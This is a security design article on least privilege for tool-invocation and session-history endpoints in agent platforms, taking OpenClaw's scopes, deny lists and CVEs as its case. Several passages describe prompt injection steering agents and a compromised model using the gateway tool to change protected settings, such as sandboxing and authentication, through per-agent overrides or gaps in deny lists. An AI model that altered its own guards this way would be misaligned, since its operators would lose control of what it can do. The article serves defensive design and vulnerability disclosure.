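# Least-privilege design for tool-invocation and session-history endpoints in agent platforms

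## Tool and session endpoints, and what least privilege asks of them

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) defines an AI agent as a large language model combined with tools, credentials and an objective, which chooses what actions to take towards that objective. An agent platform is the software around the model. It holds the credentials, runs the tools, carries messages between the agent and people, and records each conversation, or session. On many platforms, clients reach these functions through a gateway, a server process with a set of network addresses called endpoints. Each endpoint accepts one kind of request. A tool-invocation endpoint runs a named tool with given arguments, and a session-history endpoint returns the transcript of a session. A single request to one of these endpoints can change files on someone's computer or expose a private conversation, so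 the platform needs rules about who may send which requests. The usual guide to those rules is least privilege, the principle that people and programs should have only the permissions their work requires.

OpenClaw, an open-source personal AI agent, is a convenient case because its developers publish both its documentation and its security advisories. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) describes version 2.0 as a major update whose many changes included security and collaboration. Watt (2026), in *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation*, presents the sponsorship as a way to bring governance and runtime security to agents in business use. OpenClaw was built for one owner but now has teams as users too. According to its *Gateway architecture*, a single long-lived gateway process holds the connections to WhatsApp, Slack, Signal and other messaging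 services. Command-line tools, a web interface and automations connect to the gateway to control the agent. Phones and other machines, which OpenClaw calls nodes, connect to it to offer commands such as recording a screen or reporting a location. On an ordinary installation the gateway listens only to programs on the same computer, although OpenClaw's *Security* notes that the container images listen more widely by default.

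A person who wants an agent to use a tool normally asks in conversation. The model decides whether a tool would help, picks one and fills in the arguments, and the gateway runs the call. A client of the tool-invocation endpoint skips the conversation and names the tool, supplies the arguments and gets the result itself. OpenClaw's *Tools invoke API* recommends the endpoint for "calling tools without running a full agent turn" and for automations. Direct calls are more predictable because no model can misread the request, but they also remove the chance that a model would refuse a strange one. Only the gateway's rules can then block the call.

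The model's judgement is poor protection because of prompt injection, which is text in an agent's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. This text can arrive in a web page, an email or the output of an earlier tool. A gateway that runs whatever the model proposes therefore gives the attacker some of the agent's authority. For this reason, *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) puts a fixed, rule-based check between the model and the tool, and no language model takes part in the decision.

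A session-history endpoint only reads, but it can still expose sensitive material. Transcripts record what the agent saw as well as what people typed, and OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* warns that they can contain private messages, pasted secrets, file contents and command output. OpenClaw always redacts logs and transcripts, and operators can add patterns for secrets specific to their systems, but this redaction catches only what the patterns describe. OSV's *CVE-2026-33572* (2026) records that OpenClaw versions before 2026.2.17 created transcript files with permissions so broad that other users of the same computer could read them, including secrets from tool output. That flaw was in file permissions, but a history endpoint that answers the wrong caller discloses the same material. If the material includes a password, the caller can also act wherever that password works.

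### Who is calling, and what the caller may do

Several of the failures in agent platforms come from treating authentication or authorization as a substitute for the other. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives definitions that still apply. Authenticating means verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorizing means granting a principal access to certain information. A principal is the entity that receives authorizations and is thus "the unit of accountability in a computer system".

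Agent platforms commonly authenticate clients with a bearer token, a secret string that gives its authority to whoever presents it. If the operator (the person or client trusted to control the gateway) gives each client its own token, the token identifies the client. With shared-secret authentication, all clients present the same token or password, so the gateway can verify only that the caller has the secret, not who the caller is. Saltzer and Schroeder called a principal that several individuals may use a "protection group". The gateway can trace actions only to the group and cannot give its members different rights. OpenClaw's gateway token is shared in this way, and over HTTP it carries full operator rights even when the client requests fewer. Identity-bearing authentication avoids the problem by having a trusted component, such as a proxy where people log in, identify the calling person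 or service to the gateway.

Once the gateway knows the caller, it can look up the caller's scopes. A scope is a named permission that the server checks before it carries out a request. OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* lists ten, of which five are basic:

| Scope | What it permits |
|---|---|
| operator.read | Reading status, lists, logs and sessions, without changing anything |
| operator.write | Sending messages, invoking tools and making other changes; includes operator.read |
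| operator.approvals | Using the approval interfaces for command execution and plugins |
| operator.pairing | Listing, approving, rejecting and removing paired devices and nodes, and rotating or revoking their access |
| operator.admin | Everything the other operator scopes permit, plus configuration changes, updates and high-risk approvals |

The other scopes are narrower, and two of them separate session access from general gateway access. A caller can't always use a scope it has been granted. If a client holds operator.write but its session is capped at operator.read, OpenClaw only lets it read. The gateway should therefore check the caller's effective scopes, which are those left after applying every grant, cap and role limit.

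Scopes divide authority among callers who are already allowed to use the gateway. A trust boundary is a stricter division that one party's authority must not cross without a check. OpenClaw's *Identity and roles* places the main trust boundary around the whole gateway, so people who do not trust one another need separate gateways, even if an administrator assigns scopes carefully within one.

### Least privilege, complete mediation and the confused deputy

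Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper lists eight design principles for protection mechanisms. Levchenko (2017) reprints the page in *Principles* for a university computer security course. Under least privilege, every program and every user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer privileged programs to interact in unforeseen ways, and fewer to audit when someone suspects misuse. These reasons hold even without an attacker, so they apply well to agents, which can do harm simply by misreading something.

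Complete mediation is the companion principle: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder conclude that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. If it caches the result of a check to save time, it must also update that result whenever the caller's authority changes.

A gateway can follow one of these principles and violate the other. If it checks every request but all its clients carry administrator credentials, it has complete mediation without least privilege. If its scopes are finely divided but one forgotten route doesn't check them, it lacks complete mediation, and anyone who finds that route can bypass the scopes. Agent platforms tend to have many routes to the same function. For example, a client may reach a transcript through a web request, a live subscription or a tool that the agent itself can call.

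*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* finds that systems rarely achieve least privilege in practice, and that agents often choose an over-privileged tool when a less privileged one would do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) attributes the difficulty to agents' flexibility, which makes them valuable but also tempts developers to expose many tools and broad credentials from the start. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes least privilege its first principle for agents and calls for permissions that fit the current task and change with it. This is much more than the 1975 wording requires of a system with fixed users and programs.

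A program can pass every check on its own authority and still do something its user had no right to do. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Staff had given a compiler a licence to write any file in the system directory where it was stored, so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the licence, and the billing information was lost.

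The compiler's code was correct when it was written. Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler running "with authority stemming from two sources", the user's and its own licence, with no way to specify which one applied to a given write. This made it a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of a caller who lacks it. A rule against the billing file's name leaves other sensitive files exposed, and a rule against the whole directory blocks people with a legitimate reason to write there. The staff then added a system call that let the compiler select one of its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy's remedy is the capability, an unforgeable ticket that identifies an object and proves the right to use it. If the user must give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, the compiler can write debugging output only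 where the user could have written it.

An agent gateway is in much the same position as that compiler. It holds credentials for mail, files and chat accounts, and it acts on names that callers supply, such as tool names, file paths and session keys. A session key selects a session, and OpenClaw's *Trust model* describes it as "a routing selector, not an authorization token". In a prompt injection attack, the attacker's text supplies the names and arguments, and the agent acts on them with its own authority. Platforms that work with names and scopes have in effect chosen the design that Hardy argued against, probably because names are easy to pass around and every existing tool already uses them. The gateway must therefore check explicitly, on every route, that the caller is authorized, whereas holding a capability would itself have proved this.

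### Three clients of one gateway

Suppose a small company runs one gateway with three clients. A dashboard on an office screen lists the current sessions. A scheduler calls a single tool each morning to fetch the day's entries from the company calendar. An administrator changes the configuration, pairs new devices and installs updates.

The dashboard needs each session's name, status and time of last activity, but not transcripts or tools. OpenClaw's closest fit is operator.sessions.read, one of the newer scopes, but it includes the history of every session that the caller can see. The older operator.read adds logs and diagnostics, and either scope lets the office dashboard read conversations that it never displays.

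The scheduler should be able to run the calendar tool on the company calendar in one session. The mismatch is larger here because operator.write, the scope that covers tool invocation over the gateway, covers tool invocation in general, along with sending messages and everything in operator.read. No scope is specific to one tool, so any narrowing has to come from elsewhere, such as the tool policy, the allow and deny rules that decide which tools an agent or a caller can use.

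The administrator needs the operator.admin scope because configuration changes require it. Under least privilege, only the administrator should hold this credential, and they should not use it for everyday work such as reading the session list. If all three clients shared one full-rights token, anyone who copied it from the office screen could reconfigure the gateway.

### The checks a request needs

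Between the arrival of a request and the end of whatever it sets in motion, the gateway has five questions to settle, in this order:

1. Who is calling? The gateway authenticates the caller, ideally as a particular person or service and not just as a holder of the secret. Otherwise the dashboard and the administrator look alike, and the remaining checks have nothing to distinguish them by.

2. Do the caller's effective scopes cover this method? A method is a kind of operation, such as listing sessions, reading history or invoking a tool. If the dashboard sends a request to the tool-invocation endpoint, it should fail here. So should a request for a method that nobody has classified, because Saltzer and Schroeder advise designers to base access on permission and not on exclusion. OpenClaw follows this rule and denies methods that have no assigned scope.

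3. Do they cover this object? The scheduler may invoke a tool, but only the calendar tool. A colleague may read session history, but perhaps only that of certain sessions. Knowledge of the identifier proves nothing. In OpenClaw, for example, the identifier of a file from one conversation does not open that file to a caller who cannot read the conversation.

4. Do the arguments demand more authority? OpenClaw's *Session Tools* describes a tool that lists sessions and has an optional message limit. At its default of zero the tool returns only details about each session. At any higher number it also returns that many of each session's latest messages. The method and the sessions are the same in both cases, yet one call suits the dashboard and the other reads private mail, so a gateway that means to permit listing alone has to look at the number. OpenClaw makes such distinctions for several of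 its own methods. An ordinary agent turn needs operator.write, while one that carries a command to reset the session needs operator.admin.

5. Does the authority stay limited in later steps? A request may queue a job, start a second agent or create a new credential, and that work can go on long after the gateway has answered. It should run under the original caller's limits and not under the gateway's own. When someone with only operator.pairing approves a new operator device, OpenClaw lets the approval confer no scope that the approver lacks. When a session must run in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because of its creator's role, the child agents it starts inherit that requirement, even if the role later changes.

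The gateway identifies the caller first because scopes are attached to callers. It identifies the tool or session before checking arguments because an argument's meaning depends on the tool or session it applies to. A request that passes an early check can still fail a later one. OpenClaw's documentation makes this point under the heading "Method scope is only the first gate".

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* divides the subject a little differently, into the tools an agent can see, the need for a given call, its arguments, the data it returns and the delegation of work to other agents. Arguments and delegation closely match the last two checks. The need for a call is harder to check because it depends on the task, and a scope contains no information about tasks. Returned data has no counterpart among the five questions, which cover whether an operation may proceed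 but not how much of its output the caller should receive. This omission matters for session history, because a caller entitled to read a conversation may not need the tool output inside it.

Strict checks also have drawbacks, and the same paper recommends that designers count wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users alongside the attacks prevented. For example, if the scheduler's one narrow permission fails every time someone renames the calendar, the person who has to repair it each morning will eventually be tempted to give the scheduler the administrator's token.

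## OpenClaw's endpoint for invoking tools

The scheduler fetches the day's calendar entries by sending the OpenClaw gateway an HTTP request, POST /tools/invoke. The endpoint is always on and shares a port with the rest of the gateway. Its safety therefore depends on who can reach it over the network and on the checks the gateway makes. OpenClaw advises operators to keep it on the gateway's own computer or a private network and never to expose it directly to the public internet.

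### One request from start to finish

The gateway first authenticates the caller, usually by a shared token or password in the request's header. An operator can instead have a proxy identify callers, or require no credential on a private network. A caller who fails authentication gets status 401. An operator can also limit failed attempts, and a caller who exceeds the limit gets status 429 and must wait. According to OpenClaw's *Configuration*, this limit exempts the gateway's own computer by default, so a program running there can keep guessing.

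The type of authentication affects the later checks. Anyone who presents the shared secret counts as the owner. A caller identified by the proxy can give up scopes, but still counts as the owner unless it leaves out operator.admin.

The request body specifies the tool and its arguments. It can also specify a session or an agent, which affects the rules that apply to the call because many of OpenClaw's tool rules are specific to an agent. If the caller names no session, the gateway uses the agent's main session. If the caller names an agent and a session that belongs to a different agent, the gateway rejects the request as invalid with a 400 error. The body also accepts a dryRun field, but the gateway currently ignores it and runs the tool anyway.

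The gateway then works out which tools are available, using the same tool policy that governs agents' own calls. It applies the policy in layers, starting with a profile (a ready-made set of tools), followed by the allow and deny rules for the whole gateway and then those for the agent. Further rules apply if the session belongs to a group chat or if another agent started it. OpenClaw's *Multi-agent sandbox and tools* says that each layer can remove tools but can't restore one that an earlier layer denied. Profiles are an exception, because an agent's own profile replaces the gateway's and may allow more tools. OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* adds that a deny rule always overrides an allow rule, and that a non-empty allow list blocks every tool not on it.

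Some group-chat rules depend on which channel or thread a message came from. A direct call has no such message, so the caller can supply these details in optional headers. An operator shouldn't rely on group rules to restrict an untrusted caller, because the caller sets the headers and picks the session.

Tools can also come from outside servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of offering tools to agents. The same policy applies to these tools, whose names combine the server's name and the tool's, such as granola__list_meetings.

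Even if the agent's policy allows a tool, this endpoint can block it in two ways. A default deny list blocks twelve tools over HTTP. Three of the twelve (cron, gateway and nodes) are also owner-only tools, which OpenClaw reserves for callers with administrative authority. The gateway refuses these three to everyone else, even if the operator has taken them off the deny list.

If policy bars a tool, the caller gets status 404, the same as for a tool that doesn't exist. Judging by the code in OpenClaw's fix for a flaw discussed below, this is because the gateway applies the policy filters and then the HTTP deny list to its list of tools before looking up the requested one, so a barred tool is missing from the list. This usefully hides from callers which barred tools are installed, but it also makes it hard for someone debugging a script to tell a misspelt name from a forbidden tool. The gateway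 returns 403 instead when it blocks a particular call, such as one from a caller whose role requires a sandbox and who selects a session that doesn't exist yet.

If nothing blocks the call, the gateway runs the tool and returns the result with status 200. For an MCP tool, it opens a private connection to the one server that provides the tool and closes it afterwards, which makes each call slower. The gateway can't use MCP servers that require a separate login for each person, because the call doesn't include a verified sender. If it chose someone's account itself, it would repeat the mistake of Hardy's compiler and let one person use another's access. When an MCP server can't connect or list its tools, the gateway returns 500 instead of 404, so a script can distinguish an outage from a missing permission.

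### Session tools that the endpoint did not block

OpenClaw introduced the default deny list in response to a flaw. GitLab's *GHSA-943q-mwmv-hhvh* (2026), an advisory from 2 March, explains that versions before 2026.2.14 did not deny session-orchestration tools over HTTP by default. These tools include sessions_spawn, which starts an agent in a new session, and sessions_send, which sends a message to an existing session. A caller with a valid token could therefore start new agents and steer those already running, as well as run single tools. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25115 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) adds that this could lead to command execution, depending on the tool policy and where the agent ran.

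GitLab classifies the weakness as operating-system command injection, but the attack it describes needs no malformed command, only a request for a tool that the endpoint should have refused. The fix added sessions_spawn, sessions_send, gateway and whatsapp_login to the new deny list. Its tests explicitly allow an agent to use the session tools, then check that the HTTP endpoint still denies them.

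Operators can add tools to the deny list with gateway.tools.deny or remove them with gateway.tools.allow. OpenClaw's security audit warns anyone who restores a tool. OpenClaw's *feat(security): warn when gateway.tools.allow re-enables dangerous HTTP tools* makes the warning critical if the gateway listens for connections from other computers. That version of the audit had its own copy of the four tool names, so a developer who added a tool to the deny list also had to update the audit's copy.

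The advisory gives the flaw a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, which is high for an attack that requires a valid token. Anyone with the token can also send messages to agents through the gateway's other interfaces, so the deny list can't stop a token holder who can reach the whole gateway. It is more useful when the attacker can reach only this endpoint, for example through a proxy that forwards a single path. It also prevents a faulty script from starting agents.

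### The current deny list and owner-only tools

The list has since grown from four tools to twelve, and OpenClaw gives a reason for each:

| Tools | Reason for denying them over HTTP |
|---|---|
| exec, shell | They run commands directly |
| spawn | It starts arbitrary processes |
| fs_write, fs_delete, fs_move | They change, delete, move or rename any file on the gateway's computer |
| apply_patch | It can rewrite any file |
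| sessions_spawn | It starts agents remotely |
| sessions_send | It injects messages into other sessions |
| cron | It controls automations that persist |
| gateway | It could reconfigure the gateway |
| nodes | It relays commands to paired machines |

The original four tools on the list did not include exec, the most obviously dangerous tool. Of those four, only whatsapp_login is no longer on the list.

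OpenClaw made the owner-only rule stricter in March 2026. In the notes for version 2026.3.31-beta.1, it reports tightening authorization "so owner-only tools stay off HTTP invoke paths". This closed one of several routes to those tools. OSV's *CVE-2026-32051*, for example, concerns callers with operator.write who reached owner-only tools through agent runs.

The current documentation is less absolute than the March notes. An operator can use gateway.tools.allow to make the gateway tool available over HTTP again, but only to owners and administrators. OpenClaw calls this setting "an exposure override, not a scope upgrade", so callers identified by a proxy still need operator.admin to use the tool. Callers with the shared token can all use it once it is exposed, because they all count as owners.

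### What a tool can do beyond its name

Most of the twelve tools can lead to arbitrary code running on some machine, although only a few do so directly. OpenClaw denies sessions_spawn because "spawning agents remotely is RCE" (remote code execution). The caller can tell the new agent what to do, and that agent may have a shell. Cron creates jobs that keep running after the original task has ended. The nodes tool lets a caller reach system.run on another computer, which OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* equates with remote code execution on a paired Mac. Blocking exec alone would leave all these routes open.

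Similarly, denying write, edit and apply_patch doesn't make an agent read-only if exec is still available, perhaps so that the agent can run a search command. The agent can still overwrite or delete files from the shell. OpenClaw's tool policy can't prevent this because it filters tools by name and doesn't examine what exec does. For read-only agents, OpenClaw advises denying the command tools (group:runtime) as well as the tools that change files. If the agent must keep a shell, something outside the tool policy, such as a sandbox mount, has to make the files read-only.

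OpenClaw's *Configuration* explains that allowing the write tool also enables apply_patch for compatible models, but denying write leaves apply_patch available, so an agent may still be able to change files. Denying group:fs, the whole group of file tools, also removes read. To keep read and block all file changes, an operator has to deny by name each tool that can modify a file.

In ordinary use, OpenClaw can prompt a person to approve a command before an agent runs it, but the tool-invocation endpoint adds no such prompt. If authentication and tool policy let a caller reach a tool, the gateway runs it. OpenClaw describes approvals as guardrails for operators, not as a separate authorization boundary for this endpoint. An operator who re-enables exec over HTTP will therefore not be asked to approve each command.

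### Deny lists against allow lists

Whoever writes a deny list has to know about everything that belongs on it. The February list omitted exec. The current one omits write and edit. It also contains no MCP tools, because OpenClaw's developers can't know which servers an operator will connect. An operator who connects a server with a tool for deleting customer records must block that tool by hand, either in the tool policy or by adding it to the HTTP list.

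OpenClaw's gateway tool used to let an agent change OpenClaw's own settings, and a guard was meant to block changes to sensitive ones. The guard mattered even when the agent was working for the owner, because prompt injection could redirect the agent. The guard relied on a list of protected settings that developers maintained by hand. OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026) records that before version 2026.4.20 the list omitted several groups of settings, including those for sandboxing, gateway authentication and MCP servers. The developers extended the list and closed gaps that had let an agent change a protected setting through a per-agent override or by editing one entry in an array.

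The longer deny list was still incomplete because the configuration schema, which defines all the available settings, had gained settings that the list didn't cover. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) explains that a compromised model with access to the gateway tool could still save changes that affected command execution, network behaviour or credential forwarding, and that these changes could survive a restart. In version 2026.4.23, OpenClaw replaced the deny list with an allow list. Agents could then change only a few prompt and model settings and the rules for responding to mentions. The guard rejected all other changes, including changes to any new setting that developers hadn't added to the list.

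OpenClaw has since removed the gateway tool's ability to write configuration. Agents now request persistent changes through a separate setup tool, which translates each request into a defined operation and applies the permissions of the run that made it. A person must approve changes requested in a restricted run, but a run with full access needs no approval for changes that its permissions cover.

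The advisory about session tools also covered Agent Client Protocol clients, which ask for a user's permission when an agent wants to use a tool. An early version of the fix prompted users about tools on a list of dangerous names and any tool it couldn't identify, but approved the rest automatically. A further change made the client prompt for everything except reading and searching. Positive Technologies also lists a stricter test for those exceptions, because a partial text match could make another kind of tool look safe.

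An allow list is only effective if the policy is applied to the complete set of tools. GitLab's *GHSA-qrp5-gfw2-gxv4* (2026) and the security company Rapid7 both describe a flaw, CVE-2026-44998, involving bundled tools from MCP servers and from language servers, which provide information about program code. Before version 2026.4.20, OpenClaw could filter its core tools through the policy and only then add the bundled ones, so a bundled tool could remain available even though the operator's allow list excluded it. GitLab rates the flaw as medium because it required both a bundled source of tools and a policy that should have restricted them. In current versions, MCP tools go through the same policy as the rest.

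Deny lists can fail in this way too. GitLab's *GHSA-qh2f-99mv-mrcf* (2026) reports that one of OpenClaw's internal MCP connections could start a session without its deny list for exec. Whichever kind of list a platform uses, the gateway has to apply it on every route to the tool.

An allow list that refers to sets of tools can also grow without the operator changing it. In the documentation for version 2026.2.3, OpenClaw's minimal profile contained only session_status. The profile now also includes the gateway tool's maintenance actions, such as updates and restarts, although each requires an explicit request from the owner or a schedule set up by an operator. A newer setting, tools.gatewayPolicy, is stricter. It accepts only the names of individual tools, and if a tool has several actions, the operator must also list the permitted ones. The gateway enforces this policy after plugins and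 other hooks have made any changes to a call, so those changes can't bypass it. But the setting covers only work directed by a model, which excludes calls to /tools/invoke.

The main argument for deny lists is compatibility. People add plugins and MCP servers to OpenClaw that its developers have never seen, and a built-in allow list for HTTP would block all those tools until each operator added them to the list. With a deny list, an update can block tools known to be dangerous without breaking scripts that use ordinary ones. Earlier hardening had stopped programs without a user interface from making chat and session-history requests, so the March release that tightened the owner-only rule also restored default scopes for some HTTP callers.

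Measures that preserve compatibility can also remove a restriction entirely. In version 2026.2.3, if an allow list contained only plugin tools that were unknown or not loaded, OpenClaw logged a warning and ignored the list "so core tools stay available". A misspelt name could therefore disable even the strictest policy at that layer. OpenClaw now stops an agent's run before calling the model if an explicit allow list leaves no usable tools. The operator notices the mistake because the agent doesn't work. Under the old behaviour, it might have gone unnoticed for months.

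A deny list is a reasonable default for software with many unknown users, especially if each operator's allow list has already removed most tools. An operator who knows exactly what a client needs has much less reason to rely on a deny list.

### One tool for the scheduler

The company's scheduler is such a client. Suppose the calendar comes from an MCP server called calendar, which offers a tool called list_events. The operator can create an agent for the scheduler with this policy:

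```json5
{
  agents: {
    entries: {
      scheduler: {
        tools: { allow: ["calendar__list_events"] },
      },
    },
  },
}
```

The scheduler names this agent in its requests and gets a 404 for any tool other than the calendar tool, even one that a later update or plugin adds. The minimal profile alone would not achieve this, because the scheduler could still reach session_status and the maintenance actions. The gateway's general policy must also leave the calendar tool available, since the agent's allow list can't restore it. The calendar server needs its own account, because the endpoint can't use servers that require a separate login for each person.

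This policy restricts which tool the scheduler can run, but not what it does with the tool. If list_events takes a calendar name as an argument, the scheduler can read every calendar the server's account can open. The company should therefore give that account read-only access to the company calendar and nothing else.

A shared token leaves a larger gap because the allow list belongs to the agent, and the caller chooses the agent. Anyone who copies the token from the scheduler can name a different agent and, through this endpoint, use every tool that agent's policy allows and the HTTP deny list doesn't block. The token also gives them access to session history and administrative functions elsewhere on the gateway, where the scheduler's allow list has no effect.

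The operator could block more tools by adding them to gateway.tools.deny, which applies to this endpoint whichever agent the caller names. However, the operator would have to list every tool to block, which has the usual problems of a deny list. The gateway.tools.allow setting only removes tools from the default deny list, so it can't limit callers to a chosen set of tools. OpenClaw documents no setting that limits all HTTP callers to the calendar tool without also limiting the gateway's agents.

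Identity-bearing authentication is a better solution. If a proxy identifies the scheduler to the gateway, the operator can give the scheduler a role that permits only the scheduler agent. The gateway enforces that limit on this endpoint even if the selected session has no stored record, so the scheduler can't use another agent by naming it. The role would still have to include OpenClaw's `operator.write` scope, which is broader than the scheduler needs.

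## OpenClaw's endpoint for reading session history

A client can read a transcript over HTTP by requesting `/sessions/:sessionKey/history` from the OpenClaw gateway, where `:sessionKey` is the session's key. The gateway returns the conversation's messages or, if the client sets a limit, the newest ones and a cursor for paging back through the rest. The client can also hold the connection open and receive new messages as they arrive, so one permitted request may be enough to follow a conversation all day.

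The gateway filters the session history it returns. A test for this endpoint stores a reply containing both internal reasoning and a final answer, then checks that the endpoint returns only the answer (OpenClaw, 2026). The endpoint also drops the placeholder that an agent records when it has nothing to say. These filters make a transcript easier to display, but they do not affect who may read it.

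Clients can read the same transcripts by calling the chat.history method over WebSocket, a long-lived two-way connection that OpenClaw's web interface and command-line tools use.

### The missing scope check

Before version 2026.3.25, the WebSocket route required the operator.read scope for chat.history, but the HTTP route authenticated the bearer token and returned the transcript without checking the caller's scopes. A client that held only operator.approvals, the scope for approving commands, would get an error over WebSocket and the whole conversation over HTTP.

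Peng Zhou reported the flaw, CVE-2026-35657. GCVE's *OpenClaw* (2026) reprints GitHub's advisory, which lists every version up to 2026.3.24 as affected and 2026.3.25 as the first fixed version. The fix required HTTP callers to declare their scopes in the x-openclaw-scopes header, and the gateway returned history only if those scopes included operator.read. OpenClaw's test connects a client with only operator.approvals and checks that both routes refuse it with the same message, "missing scope: operator.read".

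GitHub's advisory rates the flaw as moderate, while the security company VulnCheck, which issued the CVE record, rates it as high. Both use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and describe an easy attack that works over the network, needs only a low level of access and no help from a user, and doesn't alter or disrupt anything. They differ only on the loss of confidentiality, which GitHub's advisory sets to low and VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.3.25* (2026) sets to high. The higher setting raises the score from 5.3, the figure in Positive Technologies' *Gateway HTTP Session History Route Bypasses Operator Read Scope* (2026), to 7.1. VulnCheck also scores the flaw under the older CVSS 3.1, where a high loss of confidentiality gives it 6.5, or "medium".

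Neither record includes a reason for the value chosen. In CVSS, the high value applies only when a flaw exposes all the system's information, or some information whose disclosure does direct and serious harm. That value makes sense given that transcripts contain material such as pasted passwords and command output, though the low value makes sense if everyone with a gateway token is already a trusted colleague. VulnCheck's rating seems the better guide, because the flaw only matters on gateways where an operator has deliberately withheld operator.read from someone. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no exploitation of the flaw in its assessment of 14 April 2026, which is included in VulnCheck's record.

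### The same gap in the list of models

Zhou also found the gap in /v1/models, which lists the models available through the gateway. The endpoint follows OpenAI's format so that software written for OpenAI can work with OpenClaw. The equivalent WebSocket method, models.list, requires operator.read, but the HTTP endpoint checked only the token. This flaw, CVE-2026-35619, affected versions up to 2026.3.23, and OpenClaw fixed it in 2026.3.24.

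OSV's *OpenClaw < 2026.3.24* (2026) gives the model-list flaw a score of 5.3, and GitHub's advisory for the history flaw has exactly the same CVSS values. Because a transcript is much more sensitive than a list of models, the identical values are another reason to doubt the history flaw's low rating for confidentiality.

OSV's *OpenClaw has a Gateway HTTP /v1/models Route Bypasses Operator Read Scope* (2026) traces the flaw to a scope check that covered only WebSocket requests. The gateway ran this check centrally before a request reached any method, but the HTTP endpoint had its own authentication code and no equivalent scope check. The advisory therefore suggests that HTTP endpoints call the same authorization function as WebSocket methods, so that their authorization rules can't diverge. It also suggests testing that a caller with only operator.approvals fails on the HTTP endpoint and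 that a caller with operator.read succeeds over both HTTP and WebSocket.

Version 2026.3.24 closed the gap in /v1/models but not the one in session history. A developer who repairs only the endpoint named in a report can easily miss a similar gap in a related one. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, applied to a program with several routes to the same data, means that every route needs the same check. The most reliable way to achieve this is to attach the requirement to the data or the operation and have every route look it up, so that a developer who adds a route doesn't have to remember which scope it needs.

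If a gateway checks a caller only when a connection opens, the caller can keep receiving messages after losing permission. OpenClaw had this kind of flaw with paired devices. When an operator replaced a device's token, the device's existing connections stayed open until they closed on their own. OpenClaw reports in its notes for version 2026.3.31-beta.1 that the gateway now disconnects the device as soon as its token changes.

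### What happened to clients that declared no scopes

The fix for session history changed how the gateway handles requests without a scope header. These requests had always worked, so existing clients had no reason to send the header. After the fix, the gateway treated requests without it as having no scopes. OpenClaw's test also checks that a request with a valid shared token but no scope header returns status 403.

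Other HTTP endpoints became stricter in the same period. In *An Agonizing 24 Hours*, DAO describes a service that used OpenClaw's chat endpoint. The service worked with version 2026.3.24 but failed after an upgrade to 2026.3.28, with the error "missing scope: operator.write". DAO edited the file of paired devices, tried a device's token in place of the shared one, and patched OpenClaw's compiled code to add the read, write and admin scopes before the check, but none of this worked. The error message included the missing scope but not the header for declaring it, and DAO's account doesn't mention trying the header.

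After a day, DAO went back to version 2026.3.24 and advised others to do the same. DAO blamed the change on OpenClaw's response to two other vulnerabilities, though this seems to have been a guess. The downgrade restored the service but also brought back CVE-2026-35657.

OpenClaw reversed the strict default in version 2026.3.31-beta.1. It again gave the default operator scopes to requests with a valid bearer token and no scope header, "so headless /v1/chat/completions and session-history callers work again". Headless callers are programs without a user interface. OpenClaw has since changed shared tokens to give full operator rights over HTTP, even if the scope header lists fewer.

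An earlier OpenClaw change, *fix(gateway): grant operator.read for token-only auth to fix missing scope (#48167)*, made a similar reversal. It gave operator.read back to clients that had a token or password but no paired device. Without that scope, the command-line tools and the web dashboard could not list devices or show the gateway's status. The change closed four bug reports.

Anyone who adds scopes to an interface already in use has to decide how to treat requests that don't include them. Giving those requests no permissions breaks all old clients at once, while giving them full permissions keeps old clients working but lets a caller avoid the restriction by leaving out the scopes header.

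A more fundamental problem is that the caller fills in the header. A client can use it to give up permissions it doesn't need, which limits the harm from its own bugs, but an attacker with the shared token can declare operator.read. Only a permission record kept by the server could restrict the attacker, and the server can't tell from a shared token whose record applies. The developers therefore had to either break the old clients or trust them completely.

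A more gradual change might have avoided much of the disruption. The developers could have first logged the requests that would fail, then given each client its own credential with the scopes it used, and only then enforced the check, with an error message that explained how to comply. This would have left a known flaw open for longer, so their haste is understandable, but a strict fix doesn't protect people who downgrade to avoid it.

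### Why a session key is not permission

OpenClaw's session keys are readable names, such as agent:main:main for the main session of an agent called main. Anyone who knows the pattern can guess others, and the keys also appear in session lists and in the address of each history request. Longer random keys would be harder to guess, but people would still copy them into messages and programs would write them to logs.

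A key can also end up pointing to a different conversation if someone replaces the original session. To keep an outdated key from affecting the replacement, OpenClaw requires an agent that archives or deletes another session to supply that session's separate identifier along with the key. If knowing a key gave permission to read, that permission would silently extend to any later conversation with the same key.

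The gateway therefore needs both a method check, for whether the caller may read history at all, and an object check, for whether the caller may read that particular session. The operator.read scope supplies only the method check. The fix for CVE-2026-35657 added that check to the HTTP route, but a caller who passed it could still supply the key of any session.

The two official records classify the flaw differently. GitHub's advisory lists both incorrect authorization and CWE-639, the category for software that lets a user reach someone else's records by changing an identifier. VulnCheck lists only incorrect authorization, which better matches what the fix changed.

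OpenClaw's HTTP route for stopping a session, /sessions/:sessionKey/kill, once checked neither whether the caller owned the session nor whether the caller's scopes permitted the action. OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026), an advisory from 27 March, records that any request with a valid bearer token could reach the administrator's version of the operation. A second advisory on the route, OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026) from 7 April, concerns callers whom a trusted component had identified and limited to reading. Before version 2026.4.2, they could still stop a running sub-agent because the route didn't require a write scope. Checking ownership would not necessarily have prevented this, since a person with read-only access can own the session.

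### Complaints that OpenClaw does not treat as vulnerabilities

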